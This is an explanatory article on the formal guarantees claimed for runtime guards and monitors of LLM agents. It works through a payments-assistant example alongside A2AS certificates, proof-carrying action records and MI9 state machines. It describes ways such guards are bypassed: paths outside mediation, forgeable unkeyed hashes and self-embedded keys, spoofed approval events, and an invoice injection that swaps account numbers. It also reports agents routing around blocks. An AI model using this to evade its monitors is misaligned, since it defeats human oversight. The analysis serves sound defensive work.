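# What the formal guarantees of runtime guards for LLM agents certify

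## What must a formal guarantee about a runtime guard state?

A runtime guard is software that checks an AI agent's actions while the agent runs and can allow, block, change, flag or record them. These agents use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to do next. They send email, move money, edit files and run programs. Nobody can reliably predict what an LLM will do in a given situation, so a company that connects an agent to its bank account has good reason to put a guard between them.

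Many such guards now exist, and several published since 2025 come with claims of formal assurance in the form of a signed certificate, a mathematical proof, a statistical bound on errors, or a cryptographic attestation. Comparing these claims requires a common vocabulary, most of which comes from computer security research that predates LLM agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement, but the guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. The review's search ended in May 2026, and some of the systems with the strongest claims are newer.

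### Agents, tool calls and traces

An LLM agent works in a loop. A program around the model, called the framework or harness, sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run. The model answers with text that may contain a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the payee and amount of a payment. The framework executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model only produces a request, and the software that executes it uses its own authority. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives the coding agent as the sharpest case, since a command it executes on a developer's machine carries the developer's authority, even if someone has tampered with the command in transit.

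Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) formalize the loop in *AGENTSPEC*. Given a user's instruction u and the present state sᵢ, the agent picks an action aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). The action produces an observation, from which the agent derives the next state, sᵢ₊₁. The resulting chain of states and actions is a trajectory. A trace, the more general term, is the ordered record of an agent's actions and events in one run.

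*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint that checks recorded agent runs against formal rules, concludes that the value of such checking depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. If a trace lists payments but not approvals, no rule can establish from it whether somebody approved a payment.

### A payments assistant with three rules

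Suppose a company lets an LLM agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and email, and it has two tools, one that transfers an amount to a payee and one that sends a message to a recipient. Managers record their approvals in a separate system, and each approval appears in the trace as an event. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar email-and-payments assistant to illustrate a theory of guards. The company sets three rules.

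- Rule 1: a manager approves a large transfer, say one above $10,000, before the assistant makes it.
- Rule 2: a transfer is followed by a manager's approval within 60 seconds.
- Rule 3: no personal data goes to a recipient whom the company has not approved.

Each rule is a policy, meaning it determines which traces are acceptable. A trace that contains an approval for a $40,000 transfer to a supplier, followed by the transfer, complies with Rule 1. If the transfer comes ten seconds before the approval, the trace violates Rule 1 but complies with Rule 2.

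Translating an English rule into a formal policy that a program can evaluate requires someone to make decisions, such as whether one approval may cover two identical transfers and whether an approval expires. This step can introduce mistakes that no later proof will catch. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, between 24.8% and 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

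A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no later event can repair. Formally, let P be the set of acceptable infinite traces. P is a safety property if, for every trace x not in P, there is some n such that no continuation of the first n events of x is in P. Those n events form a bad prefix. For Rule 1, a bad prefix ends with a large transfer that no approval precedes. For Rule 2, it ends when sixty seconds have passed without an approval. "The assistant eventually pays every invoice" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has waited, the payment may still come. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same distinction for access to a shared resource. A requirement that access never be denied forever is not a safety property, but a maximum waiting time is.

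Rule 3 is a safety property only if it is read as forbidding messages to unapproved recipients whose text contains personal data. Sending such a message is a violation that nobody can undo. The company might mean something stronger, that no unapproved recipient can work out personal data from what the assistant does. For example, an assistant that writes to a supplier only on days when a certain employee is ill reveals health data, even if its messages contain none. Schneider showed that such information-flow policies are not properties of single traces, because whether information leaks in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. A guard that watches one run at a time cannot enforce exactly that policy, but it can enforce a stricter one that implies it. From here on, Rule 3 covers only the text of messages.

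Rule 3 still depends on a fact that software cannot simply look up, which is whether a text contains personal data. A yes-or-no fact that a policy refers to is called a predicate. A program can check the predicate "the amount exceeds $10,000" by reading the amount from the arguments of the call. For personal data, the guard needs a judge, a fallible classifier that estimates the predicate and is often another language model. In Ray's definition, the judge computes a score from the trace and the proposed action, and outputs yes when the score reaches a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of a yes when the true answer is no, and its miss rate is the probability of a no when the true answer is yes. Raising the threshold can lower the false-alarm rate but risks more misses. Both rates also depend on the population of messages they are defined over, and a judge that does well on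 English invoices may do badly on scanned payslips.

### Monitors and gates

A guard can be a monitor, which may detect a violation only after the action, or a gate, which decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a guard for software-engineering agents, is a gate. It holds each request that a tool makes to the operating system until a decision is made, and the preprint contrasts this with approaches that observe events and react afterwards.

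A gate can stop an unapproved payment, whereas a monitor that reports a $40,000 transfer one second later has not kept the money in the account. But a gate is not always the stronger choice. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, and its standard example of the second kind is a clock tick. A violation of Rule 2 is complete when the sixtieth second passes. No gate can prevent that, so a gate could uphold the rule only by refusing every transfer. A monitor cannot enforce the rule either, but it can raise an alarm the moment the deadline passes.

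Refusing every transfer shows why a gate needs two separate properties. Soundness means that no violating trace gets through the gate. Transparency means that the gate neither blocks nor alters any compliant trace. Neither property is enough alone, because a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. Ray requires transparency at every step, meaning that as long as the proposed actions comply, the actions that take effect must match them one by one.

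Neither term covers whether the agent finishes its work. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a guard blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. The result has not yet been replicated, but it suggests that a high blocking rate does not show that the system works.

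### Where a guard can intercept an action

A guard can check only what passes through it. It usually sits inside the agent framework, on the tool protocol, or on the network path to the model.

Inside the framework, the guard is code that runs just before the framework executes a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks for such guards in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and in LangChain, a library for building agents. The framework waits for the guard's decision, so even if a malicious invoice causes the model to request a transfer, the guard still checks the request. The guard receives the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the session, but it does not monitor what the tool does after it starts. If the payments assistant also has a tool for running scripts, the guard receives the call that starts a script but not any connection the script then opens to the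 bank.

A framework uses a tool protocol to communicate with the servers that host its tools. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 so that a tool written once would work with many agents. At this layer, the guard is a proxy between the framework and the tool server, and it receives the full content of each request but not the session behind it. *Governed MCP* (2026) argues that MCP is the right chokepoint because every tool invocation uses the same protocol method, whichever framework sends it, so one gateway can mediate them all. However, functions that the framework runs within its own process never reach the gateway, and neither do calls to tool servers that the framework starts on the same machine, unless someone routes them through it.

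A guard can also sit on the network path between the framework and the model. Invariant Labs, a vendor, describes in its documentation a proxy that intercepts every call to the model together with the agent's current context, applies rules to it, forwards it, and checks the response and any tool calls in it before the framework receives them. Such a guard has access to the conversation, including the invoice that prompted the transfer. It checks the proposed tool call but does not observe its execution, and it receives the outcome only if the framework reports it in a later call to the model. This position also carries a risk, because the proxy has to end the encrypted connection from the agent and open another to the model's provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that the agent then cannot tell from outside whether it gets the provider's exact response or a substitute.

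*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, and tests guards in different positions against a record taken in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set-up combined the framework's own permission checks with a gateway in front of the tool servers. Together these checked every tool call, but eight of the 15 test actions still took effect without any check, including direct network connections and file writes. By the preprint's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every position above the kernel, so adding guards there provides more information but doesn't cover those paths.

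Moving the guard into the kernel helps only partly. In principle, it can inspect 13 of the 15 paths there, but it works with file names and network addresses and cannot tell which tool or session they belong to. The one kernel-level guard that Toyoda and colleagues ran checked seven of the 15 test actions and missed all seven tool calls. Their tests exercised only four of the 15 paths, and their conclusions about the rest are reasoned from the designs. *Kairos* (2026) moves the guard further out, running the agent in a virtual machine whose network traffic and file changes pass through the guard. There, a tool call and a script that the agent wrote arrive as the same kind of event.

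The guarantee must state the condition of complete mediation, which means that every action that matters passes through the guard. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists complete mediation, tamper-proofness and verifiability as the three classical properties of a reference monitor, the traditional name for a guard that checks every access. The preprint claims complete mediation for its own guard because, as deployed, that guard is the only route from the model to the tool server. A proof about the guard's code cannot establish this, because it depends on the installation. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) states explicitly that its security property holds wherever the operator places the guard, as long as all calls with side effects pass through it and the policy stays out of the agent's reach.

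### The five parts of a guarantee

"The guard is formally guaranteed" could mean several things about the payments assistant, any of which can be true while the others are false. It could mean that someone has signed a certificate describing how the assistant behaves, or that someone has proved that the guard's code never passes a large transfer without an earlier approval. It could mean that violations have a probability below 1% in a statistical model fitted to past runs, or that the judge for Rule 3 misses, on average, at most 5% of messages with personal data among messages like those in a test set. Or it could mean only that a particular version of the guard ran on a particular request, whatever it decided.

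Readers can tell such claims apart only if whoever makes them specifies the object, property, strength, assumptions and adversary.

The object of a guarantee is what it covers, which may be the policy, the guard's code, a mathematical model of the agent, or a single run. A proof that the company's three rules never contradict each other covers the policy, but does not show that the code implements the rules. A guarantee can also cover only part of a guard's code. *Agenra* (2026) proves properties of the core functions that authorise calls, but lists the Python code that carries calls to that core among the parts that users have to trust.

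The property is what the guarantee claims about that object. The claim that a guard "enforces Rule 1" is incomplete unless it specifies whether "enforces" means soundness, transparency or both, and which reading of the rule applies.

A guarantee must state its strength, meaning whether it covers every run or gives a probability. If it gives a probability, it must also state what the probability is taken over, which may be runs of the agent, messages that a judge scores, or the random choice of the examples that set the judge's threshold. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines compliance as a probability over whole sessions, and its earlier version combined such probabilities for several agents by assuming a form of independence between them. Ray uses "certified" both for enforcement on every stream of actions, assuming the predicates are correct, and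 for an average bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and says that neither amounts to universal safety.

A guarantee must also state its assumptions, which nearly always include complete mediation. Rule 1 needs a record of approvals that the assistant cannot forge, Rule 2 needs a trustworthy clock, and any statistical bound for Rule 3 needs future messages to resemble the ones used for testing. Ray proposes a similar minimum reporting standard, in which a guard's designers would state the policy language, the trusted data, the judge's target error rates, the population used for any calibration and the margin they allow for attack. They would also report whether the agent can notice that the guard has blocked it, since it may then try something else.

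Finally, a formal guarantee must define the adversary, meaning who may try to break the guard and with what powers. Someone who can write an invoice is a much weaker opponent than someone who administers the server. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), which describes a guard on the tool protocol, states that the guard trusts the service that issues login tokens and the registry of tools. It does not defend against a stolen signing key or a malicious tool description planted in the registry. *Agentao* (2026) treats tool outputs, outside content and the model's own plans as untrusted, and states that it does not formally prove that unsafe behaviour cannot occur.

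For Rule 1, a guarantee with all five parts might read: "In every run, the gate's code executes no transfer above $10,000 unless the trace already contains an unused approval for the same payee and amount. This assumes that every transfer passes through the gate and that only managers can record approvals. It holds even if an attacker writes all the text that the model reads, but not if the attacker controls the machine." The guarantee would still hold if a manager approved every request without reading it. *Agenra* limits its guarantee in the same way. Its guard checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

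## What does a behaviour certificate certify?

A behaviour certificate is a file that lists what an agent may do, such as which tools it may call, which files it may open and which commands it may run. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the security vendor Wallarm, proposes such certificates as one of five controls in a security framework for agents. Other guard designs use the word "certificate" differently, for a machine-checked proof or a statistical bound on errors.

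The agent's developer can supply the certificate, or the organisation that uses the agent can inspect the agent and sign one itself. A software module loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it through checks in the source code, which inspect the parameters of tool calls and requests for files and other resources. The certificate therefore configures access control inside the agent framework. Wallarm advertises this with the sentence "If it's not certified, it doesn't happen." That is true only under complete mediation, which can fail if the certificate permits a tool that runs scripts.

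Neelou's 2025 paper gives no formal guarantee and contains no theorem or experiment. Neelou, who leads the project, nevertheless criticised existing products as "point solutions with no security guarantees" in Help Net Security's *A2AS framework targets prompt injection and agentic AI security risks*.

### A certificate for the payments assistant

Neelou and colleagues print a short example for an assistant that compiles reports from email. In much the same format, a certificate for the payments assistant might look like this:

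```json
{
  "agent_id": "payments-assistant-v1",
  "permissions": {
    "email": { "provider": "gmail" },
    "files": { "read": "./invoices/" },
    "functions": [
      { "name": "call:email.send_message" },
      { "name": "call:bank.transfer" }
    ]
  }
}
```

With this certificate, the module would refuse a request to delete a file or start a program. But it would allow a $40,000 transfer that no manager has approved, because the certificate permits transfers in general.

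Rule 1 requires a manager's approval before a large transfer. The paper's example has no field for an amount. The checks inspect parameters, so a richer format could set a limit of $10,000. But the rule also depends on an earlier event, the manager's approval, and a list of permissions does not refer to earlier events. The company could work around this by giving the assistant a transfer tool that refuses amounts above $10,000 and certifying only that tool. The gate would then be sound for Rule 1 but not transparent, because it would also block large transfers that a manager has approved. The company could instead build the approval check into the transfer tool. The tool's code would then enforce Rule 1, and the certificate would only keep the assistant from moving money with another tool.

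Rule 2, the 60-second deadline, is even harder to express, because it concerns an event after the transfer. For Rule 3, a certificate with a field for recipients could restrict messages to approved addresses. This restriction is stricter than the rule, because it also blocks harmless messages to everyone else, but it needs no judge to decide what counts as personal data. So the permission list expresses none of the three rules exactly, although it can enforce stricter versions of Rules 1 and 3.

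Neelou and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a financial assistant extracts payment details from invoices and a later step uses its output to schedule payments. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice that makes the assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. The proposed certificate restricts the assistant to reading, so it cannot schedule or approve payments itself. But a read-only assistant can still output the wrong account number, and the company may then pay the attacker. Requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts would catch this. The paper puts that requirement not in the certificate but in its "codified policies", which are text that the model reads.

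### Controls that depend on the model

The five controls differ in what has to work for them to have any effect.

| Control | What it adds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour certificates | A list of permitted tools, files and commands | Code that checks each action |
| Authenticated prompts | A hash attached to each input | Code that checks the hash |
| Security boundaries | Tags around text from users and tools | The model treating tagged text with suspicion |
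| In-context defences | General security instructions in the context | The model following the instructions |
| Codified policies | The company's own rules in the context | The model following the rules |

The company could write "ask a manager before any transfer above $10,000" into a codified policy. A capable model may well comply nearly every time, but if it requests such a transfer without asking, the policy text cannot stop it, and the certificate above lets the request through. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misinterpret such text or comply only partly, and that small models may lack the reasoning ability to use it. They answer that the controls back each other up, but Rule 1 has no backup unless somebody writes the approval check in code.

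Tags have a similar weakness. *INFUSE* (2026) explains that they change only the framing of a text, so an injected instruction still reaches the model in full. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested simple instructions and delimiters on a paper-review task and found that models remained consistently vulnerable across context lengths. Neither benchmark appears to have tested A2AS's own wording, which could work better, but the A2AS paper gives no measurements for its claim that in-context defences significantly reduce attack success. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends enforcing security boundaries in application code rather than relying on the model to restrict its own behaviour. The certificate fits that advice better than A2AS's other controls do.

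### Authenticated prompts and the missing key

For authenticated prompts, the framework computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from an input's origin, content and metadata. If code later recomputes the hash and gets a different value, the input has changed, and the code can reject it before the model reads it.

This protects against someone who can change the text but not the hash. Standard hash functions are public, so an attacker who can replace both the text and the hash can write a new text m′, compute H(m′) and attach the result. The usual remedy is a keyed hash such as HMAC, which computes a tag t = HMAC(k, m) from the text and a secret key k. An attacker without k cannot produce a valid tag for a new text.

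Neelou and colleagues mention HMAC only as an analogy. They write that a request can include a "signature", but they don't specify the algorithm, who holds a key or how the checking code obtains a key. The hashes in their examples have eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits. If a real system used unkeyed hashes that short, an attacker could find a second text with the same hash after about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can manage.

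The hash can show that an invoice has not changed since the framework processed it, but not who wrote it, even if the key is kept secure. The framework receives the invoice from outside and computes the hash itself, so a fraudulent invoice also gets a valid hash. One of the paper's illustrations shows a tool response that carries a hash even though it contains an injected instruction. To show that it wrote the invoice, the supplier would have to sign it before sending it.

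Siddhant-K-code, an independent developer, filled the gap in *A2AS PoC* with HMAC and a shared secret. The demonstration stores the secret in the certificate file, so anyone who can read the certificate can forge prompts. The certificate also has a setting that requires human involvement before sensitive writes, which is closer to Rule 1 than the paper's example is. The developer lists five test scenarios, simulates command execution and warns against using the code in production.

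### The certificates of 2026

In January 2026, the A2AS project offered certificates to several open-source projects. The certificate it issued for VeriFact, a fact-checking tool, has 383 lines and follows version 0.1.2 of a schema (A2AS, 2026). It contains much that the 2025 example lacked, including an issuer, a date and a digital signature. It also identifies five source files and the commit (saved version of the code) it describes.

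Most of the file lists the source code's imported libraries, functions and function parameters. Some entries are too vague for a guard to enforce limits on which tools an agent may call or which files it may read. For the agent that gathers evidence, the certificate lists the tools as "variable" and "dynamic", gives the name of a setting as the model, and has only a variable called "path" under files.

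Adding a certificate also does not install a guard. A2AS (2026) requested adding one to DiffGraph-CLI, a code-analysis tool. The request describes certificates as "declarative manifests" and states that it leaves the agent's code, prompts and configuration unchanged. CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, reported that four entries in that certificate gave the wrong location for a module.

Wallarm has since built certificates into a commercial product. According to its documentation, *Behavior Cert*, the product can draft a certificate from an agent's observed behaviour, which a human then reviews and signs. The product flags later departures from the certificate as findings and, if a further option is enabled, also proposes a blocking rule. The certificate therefore serves mainly as a reference against which a monitor checks the agent's behaviour. Because the draft is based on past behaviour,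 the signed certificate will also include anything the agent was already doing wrong, unless the reviewer notices and removes it. None of these documents reports how often a certificate has stopped an attack.

### A certificate for a single action

A manager's approval concerns one particular transfer, so it fits better in a record of that transfer than in a standing list of permissions. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, designs such a record. The certificate for an action a is

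C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a)).

E(a) describes the action and its context, such as who requested it and where the data or money would go. Q_r(a) holds receipts from the software that runs the agent, and Q_h(a) holds human approvals. P(a) holds the material needed to replay the decision, and I(a) holds integrity references such as hashes.

For a $40,000 transfer, the system would fill in this record at five checkpoints:

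1. Before the transfer, it decides whether to allow it, block it, simulate it first or ask for approval.
2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It notes what the agent relied on, for example that the invoice matched an order.
4. It waits for a manager if the decision calls for one.
5. It records the outcome. A blocked transfer gets a record too.

This covers what Rule 1 needs, provided that the approval can hold up the transfer. That depends on how the company has connected the system to the agent, which Wang's certificate records. In the class "pre_execution_gate", the system or an attached guard can pause the action before it takes effect. In the class "observe_only", evidence arrives after the agent has taken or abandoned the action. Two further classes cover cases where another guard enforced the decision or where the action ran without a firm check beforehand.

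The name refers to proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof of its safety. Wang's "proof" is a bundle of evidence. To replay a decision, the system recomputes the description of the action, the risk result and the policy snapshot, compares them with the stored versions, and reports any differences or missing evidence. A successful replay shows that the record still agrees with the recomputed decision. It cannot show that the recorded amount is the amount the bank received, or that the person who clicked "approve" was the manager. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) aims for something stronger, a certificate that an action has passed a check against a formal specification.

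Wang tested the system on 24 scenario templates, each replayed in four kinds of agent software, which gave 96 traces. The system chose the expected response in all 96, compared with 58.3% for a set of static rules and 37.5% for a simple scoring method. Wang cautions that a perfect score does not mean the problem is solved. Wang also withholds the scenarios and decision thresholds from the preprint, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the benchmark was fitted to the system. Only about half of the expected receipts were present (a completeness of 0.516), because some of the agent software reports actions only after they happen.

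Wang also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. Without the information about where an action's effects would go, accuracy fell to 87.5%. Without the integrity part, accuracy stayed at 100%, but none of the records kept a stable digest. A system can therefore make the right decisions but keep records that nobody can verify. It can also keep verifiable records of bad decisions, since hashing preserves them just as well as good ones.

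### What a signature proves

The VeriFact certificate uses Ed25519, a standard signature scheme. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As long as the private key stays secret, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed exactly this text. The signature identifies the holder only if the reader knows from another source whose key it is. The VeriFact file contains its own public key, so a forger could change the permissions, sign the new version with a new key and replace the public key in the file. A reader who relied on the key in the file would still find the signature valid.

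When an organisation signs its own certificate, the signature adds no outside judgement. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft rather than a finished standard, requires signatures from both the agent's owner and a policy authority. Under its rules, the recipient refuses a document if both signatures verify under the same key. This check doesn't stop one person from signing in both roles with two keys.

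A signature also stays valid when the agent changes. *ANS v2* (2026), an IETF draft for a registry of agents, describes certificates that remain valid after the audited code has changed. Lin, a maintainer who received an A2AS certificate, writes in *Security Declaration for AI Agents* that it applies to one commit and that someone has to regenerate and sign it whenever the agent's core functions change. However, VeriFact's certificate names some models only by a setting, so an operator could switch models without changing the code. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes including a hash of the agent's tool list in the certificate, so that any change of tools invalidates it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would also tie certificates to the model version and make them expire, but presents these as design requirements that its pilot study did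 not test.

None of this makes the declaration adequate. Even if the company signed the payments certificate above with a perfectly managed key, the assistant could still transfer $40,000 without approval. Neelou and colleagues warn that a misconfigured certificate can create "a false sense of security", and leave the configuration to the operator.

The signature also doesn't show that the agent kept to the declaration, because the issuer signs before the agent runs. Evidence of compliance has to come from the run. Remote attestation, a signed statement from isolated hardware about which code it loaded, can help show that the guard was in place. Wang's certificates come from the run, but they depend on what the agent's software reports. A hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the system wrote it.

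## What does conformance to a finite-state machine establish?

A finite-state machine (FSM) can express Rule 2, the 60-second deadline for approvals, but a list of permissions cannot. An FSM has finitely many states and moves between them as events arrive, so its current state records as much of the history as the rule needs. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that checks agents with such machines.

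MI9 has six components. The conformance engine runs the state machines. Another component scores how autonomous an agent is, and so how closely MI9 should watch it. The other four record events, adjust permissions, look for statistical changes in behaviour and contain an agent after a violation. In the 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues also claim "formal security guarantees" for the part that tracks delegated permissions, which they change to "strict security guarantees" in the workshop version. Neither version contains a theorem, and in the workshop's checklist they answer "no" to whether the paper makes theoretical contributions.

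### From a rule to a machine

The engine works on a stream of events in a common format, the Agentic Telemetry Schema. The schema has three categories of events: cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory; action events, such as calling a tool; and coordination events, such as messaging other agents or requesting human help. Each event includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy context.

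An adapter translates each agent framework's events into this format. Its coverage is broad for LangChain and CrewAI, which let outside code register for callbacks, but narrower for OpenAI's development kit, which mainly exposes action events.

A rule can contain event predicates, which test an event's attributes, ordering constraints, which require one event to follow another, and time limits. In the workshop version, Wang and colleagues write a rule as

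R = ⟨P_start, P_seq, Δ_max⟩,

where P_start is the event that triggers the rule, P_seq is the sequence that must follow, and Δ_max is the time allowed. For Rule 2, P_start is a call to the bank-transfer tool, P_seq is a single approval by someone with the role of manager, and Δ_max is 60 seconds. The engine compiles this into a machine that starts in an idle state, moves to "pending approval" when a transfer occurs, and reaches an accepting state if the approval arrives in time.

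Each agent has its own instance of the machine, so one agent's transfer does not start the clock for another. The engine updates one machine per active pattern, so processing an event takes O(k) time, where k is the number of active patterns. This time does not grow as the agent runs, because each machine stores a state and not the whole trace. Patterns usually have fewer than ten events, a limit that Wang and colleagues justify partly by the need for people to audit the rules.

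### Rule 2, event by event

Suppose the payments assistant transfers $40,000 at second 0 in each of two runs. A manager approves the transfer at second 50 in one run and at second 75 in the other.

| Second | Compliant run | State afterwards | Violating run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant calls the transfer tool | Pending approval | Assistant calls the transfer tool | Pending approval |
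| 20 | Assistant reads an invoice | Pending approval | Assistant reads an invoice | Pending approval |
| 35 | A clerk approves | Pending approval | A clerk approves | Pending approval |
| 50 | A manager approves | Accepting | Nothing | Pending approval |
| 60 | Nothing | Accepting | Time limit expires | Violation |
| 75 | Nothing | Accepting | A manager approves | Violation |

The clerk's approval changes nothing because it fails the test for the manager's role. No event occurs at second 60 in the violating run, so the engine needs its own clock to detect that the manager's approval is missing.

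The engine then passes the violation to an escalation controller, which can apply one of four levels of containment: monitoring the agent more closely, blocking new plans, removing certain tools, or isolating the agent in an environment where tools only simulate their effects. By then the $40,000 has left the account, but MI9 can still stop the next transfer. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) accordingly describes MI9 as emphasizing monitoring, detection and containment.

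MI9 can also act as a gate in some cases. In one of the paper's examples, an agent goes from market analysis to client outreach to executing a trade, and the engine blocks the trade until a person authorises it. This resembles Rule 1, but the sequence in R comes after the trigger, so Rule 1 fits this format only if the trigger is the request for a transfer and the framework holds that request until the approval arrives. An adapter that only records tool calls cannot do this.

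*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a gate of this kind for an agent that responds to computer incidents. Its monitor blocks a destructive repair if the approval is missing or too old. This time limit runs from the approval to the action, so the monitor can check it before anything irreversible happens. The demonstration consists of four runs with a small language model and only illustrates the mechanism.

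### What counts as conformance

Let x be what happened in a run and C(x) the stream of events that reached the engine. The engine computes a verdict V(C(x)) deterministically, so the same stream with the same timing always leads to the same state. Conformance means that the reported events match the pattern. To conclude that the run itself complied with Rule 2, the company also needs V(C(x)) = V(x), which depends on the adapters, the network and whoever produces the events. If the company adds a second payment tool under a name that the rule does not mention, the machine does not respond to payments made with that tool.

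Wang and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The event stream covers at least the agent's actions.
- Events arrive out of order only within a bounded window.
- MI9 can pause or contain the agent.

Rule 2 also works only if events are reported truthfully. If the assistant, or an attacker who controls it, emits a false approval event with a manager's role attached, the machine accepts it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may target MI9's own mechanisms, but leave tests against such attacks to future work.

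Even accurately recorded events may not mean what the rule assumes. In two public datasets, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* counts a call as an approval if the tool's name contains a word such as "approve", "confirm" or "verify", unless the name begins with a read-only prefix such as "get_". A call to a tool named "verify_address" would therefore count as approval for a later payment, and for every other later action in the same trace. The monitor evaluates its formula correctly in these cases, but this establishes only that a call with a matching name came before the action, not that anyone approved it.

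MI9's dual-control example has a similar gap because it doesn't tie an approval to a particular transfer. Suppose the assistant makes one transfer at second 0 and another at second 10, and a manager approves only the first, at second 20. A single machine for this agent is already in "pending approval" when the second transfer arrives. The approval then moves it to the accepting state, and the machine doesn't detect that the second transfer was never approved. The company could prevent this by running one machine per transfer and requiring the approval event to carry that transfer's identifier. MI9's predicates can test any attribute, so the rule language allows this if the events contain the identifier.

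The way MI9 assigns machines to agents leaves two further questions open. The engine selects the machines for an event by the agent's identity, but in the dual-control example a different agent, with a manager's role, emits the approval. An implementation must therefore link the approval to the payments assistant's machine, and Wang and colleagues do not specify how. The engine also deletes an agent's machines when the agent's session ends. If the assistant makes a transfer and its session closes 30 seconds later, before the approval deadline, the engine will not report a missing approval unless it keeps the machine running or treats an unfinished obligation as a violation.

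### Can a late event cause a false alarm?

Events from different systems may reach the engine in the wrong order. MI9 buffers them for a limited period, the reordering window, to restore the order. Wang and colleagues claim that this preserves the machine's semantics if causally related events arrive within the window. The engine processes later events as they arrive, "potentially leading to false negatives but never false positives". They conclude that the system will never mistakenly halt a legitimate workflow, which they consider worse than occasionally missing a violation.

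Suppose the reordering window is 5 seconds. The assistant makes a transfer at second 0, and the engine receives the event immediately. A manager approves the transfer at second 50, within the 60-second limit, so the run complies with Rule 2. But the approval system is slow, and the approval reaches the engine only at second 70, 20 seconds late and therefore outside the reordering window. At second 60, the machine is still in "pending approval", and it remains there at second 65, when an engine that allows for the reordering window stops waiting. If the engine then reports a violation, the report is a false alarm.

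The paper does not rule this out. It says that the machine "may trigger" a violation when the time limit expires, which allows for an engine that waits, but it also says that timeouts trigger immediate governance actions. If the approval event records when the manager acted, the engine could withdraw the alarm at second 70, but by then MI9 may already have taken the transfer tool away from the assistant and halted a legitimate workflow.

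If delays have no limit, no engine can avoid this problem. Until second 70, the engine receives the same events in the run above as in a run where the manager never approves, so it must reach the same verdict in both. An alarm at second 65 would be false in the first run and correct in the second. Waiting longer does not help, because whatever time T the engine waits until before raising an alarm, the approval might arrive at T + 1. An engine that never raises a false alarm under unlimited delay can therefore never report a missing approval, and reporting missing approvals is its only task under Rule 2.

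The engine will neither miss a violation nor raise a false alarm if every event carries a trustworthy timestamp from its source and arrives within w seconds, and the engine waits until second 60 + w to decide. With w = 5, for example, an approval given at second 58 may arrive at second 62, so an engine that decided at second 60 would raise a false alarm.

Rules about order have the same weakness even when they set no deadline. Suppose a manager approves a transfer at second 10 and the assistant requests it at second 20, but the approval event doesn't arrive until second 35. An engine that processes events in the order they arrive will wrongly report a violation of Rule 1. If the assistant instead requests the transfer before the manager approves it, but the request event arrives after the approval event, the engine will miss a real violation.

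The claim holds for rules that set an upper limit, such as at most five transfers in a minute. An engine that ignores late events may undercount transfers but never overcount them, so it can only miss violations. This again requires source timestamps. If the engine uses arrival times, a network delay can bunch six transfers from the past ten minutes into a few seconds and trigger a false alarm.

Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues measured such effects in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026), using 757,932 network packets recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. Each rule checks whether a matching event falls within a time window. Losing an event often did little harm because the window contained other matches, but reordering could move events into a window and create false matches. In the cases they measured, false matches were the more frequent distortion. In a separate test, merging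 the receivers' records without aligning the clocks raised the apparent coverage of one rule by 79.9 percentage points.

Kekatos and colleagues count invented matches as false alarms for their rules. Under Rule 2 a match is an approval, so an invented one would hide a violation instead. Sorting events by trusted source timestamps avoids the problem, but it requires buffering and synchronised clocks, and it adds delay. The data come from internet measurements, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents.

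Other work on runtime verification (the checking of running systems against formal rules) explicitly accounts for incomplete information. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a logic with three truth values, so a monitor does not have to return "complied" or "violated" while messages may still be missing. In the example, the verdict at second 65 would be "unknown". The monitor could settle it once it could rule out an approval still in transit, for example because the approval system numbers its messages. This keeps the verdicts sound, but someone still has to decide what the assistant may do while the verdict is unknown.

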